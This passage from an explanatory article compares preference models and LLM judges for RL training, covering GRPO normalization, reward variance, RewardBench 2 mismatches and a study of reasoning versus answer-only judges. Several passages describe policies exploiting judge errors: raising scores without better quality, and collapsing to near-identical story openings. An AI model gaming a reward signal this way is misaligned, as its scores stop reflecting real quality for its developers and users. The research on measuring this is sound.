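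The example assumes that tiny differences in score are reliable. Random errors of about 0.05 would hardly affect the spread scorers, but they would mostly determine the flat scorer's ranking, and normalization would turn them into rewards as large as any others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.04 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 51% of the time. Normalization gives a prompt with gaps this small as much influence as one where the preference model is nearly certain.

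Normalization also can't create differences that the sample doesn't contain. If the policy writes an excellent response once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain one. In the rest, GRPO magnifies whatever reward differences exist among eight mediocre responses.

Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about multiplying all the rewards. When the reward variance is low, the true slope is so small that sampling noise can exceed it, and multiplying the rewards enlarges both. In their preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards did not change the results. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the preference model to leave larger gaps between scores. They also report that their conclusions carry over to training with GRPO. Normalizing within groups therefore corrects the scale of the scores but does not help when the preference model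 barely distinguishes between the policy's responses.

### A good preference model for one policy may be poor for another

Variance depends on both the policy and the preference model. If a policy almost never writes the kind of response that a preference model scores highly, the policy learns little from it. Razin and colleagues prove that one preference model can be better than another for some starting policies and worse for others, even when all the policies start with the same average quality.

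They checked this with four public preference models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and policies from two families. The preference model that produced the best policy differed from one policy to the next. The preference model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to improve accordingly.

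*RewardBench 2* found that results dropped sharply when the team trained its policy with preference models built from a different version of the same Llama base model, even for some of the benchmark's top scorers. Results also dropped when the preference model had learned from different prompts from the ones used in PPO. A benchmark score alone doesn't show either mismatch. The team advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring preference model, starting from their own model, instead of downloading the finished one. This can't be a universal rule, since NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a judge built from Alibaba's Qwen3.

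### Judges that reason against judges that only answer

Raychev and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of accuracy and training results in October 2026. They studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold model is the 32B judge described earlier, which learned from votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. It labeled about 21,800 other pairs to train the smaller judges, which have 0.6B to 14B parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that only answered.

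The team then used both kinds to train policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters with an online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories for a prompt and the judge picks one. If $y^+$ is the story it picks and $y^-$ the other, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

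where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. Every ten steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with others, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was when its judge only answered.

| Policy | Judge | Advantage of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
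| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate kind of judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average advantage was 126 points, enough to win about two in three comparisons. The scores of policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

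The size of the scores can't explain this result, because DPO uses only the judge's choice. But it still matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. The researchers point out that a wrong verdict reverses a pair's effect on the policy, and that some pairs have a much larger effect than others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train very different policies. The stories also change during training. The judges learned from stories written by people, and the researchers hypothesize that a judge that reasons may have learned arguments that work for those stories but not for stories written by a policy.

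#### Stopping the judge's training early

A second experiment compared versions of one 4B reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The judge's agreement with the gold model rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300. This comparison avoids a weakness of the main one, where the two kinds of judge differed in both training method and whether they reasoned. But it covers only one judge, and the ratings are noisy. In a related run, a policy's rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps.

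#### Larger judges still helped

Accuracy was a poor guide to which kind of judge to use, but larger judges still helped. The table shows the average of the five highest ratings in each run with a 4B policy.

| Judge size | Answer only | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

With a 4B answer-only judge, the same size as the policy, the score was 1467. Making the answer-only judge larger than the policy therefore kept raising the score, while the 14B reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8B one. In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size adds 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size adds 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The formula has six fitted numbers for 16 runs, so it describes these experiments better than it predicts new ones.

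#### How far to trust the result

No person rated the stories. The gold model that rated them is an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges, and it may share biases unrelated to good writing with the other answer-only judges. If so, policies trained with those judges would get higher ratings without writing better stories.

The team ran a small check with another judge, a 235B model also from the Qwen3 family. It compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, using 4B policies trained with either a 4B or a 14B judge. It chose the stories from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). It chose them in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judge was the 4B model and in 25 of 40 when it was the 14B model. Eighty comparisons are too few to confirm the advantage of answer-only training or rule it out.

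Another reason for doubt is that a judge comparing two stories for one prompt can't detect that a policy starts almost every story identically, which a person reading ten stories would notice at once. When a 4B policy trained with a 4B answer-only judge reached its highest rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Training with reasoning judges also made the writing more uniform, though in this setting it produced fewer duplicated lines.

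The experiment gives good evidence that agreement on a fixed set of stories doesn't determine which judge trains the policy the gold model scores highest. It gives weak evidence that reasoning makes judges worse at training policies, and no evidence about subjects such as mathematics, where reasoning might help more.

### What accuracy is good for

A developer using best-of-N can reasonably choose the most accurate preference model, provided the accuracy test resembles the intended use. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate preference model is always optimal for best-of-N, because the method uses only the model's ranking of responses.

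Accuracy can rule out preference models that would give the policy a weak or misleading training signal, but a lead of two or three points on a public benchmark is a poor reason to choose one good model over another. Accuracy on the policy's own responses is more relevant, and a developer can also measure how widely the scores spread on those responses with almost no extra work. The developer still can't tell from either measurement which of the preference model's mistakes a policy will learn to exploit after thousands of training steps. To find out, the developer has to train policies with the two or three best candidates and have people compare the results.
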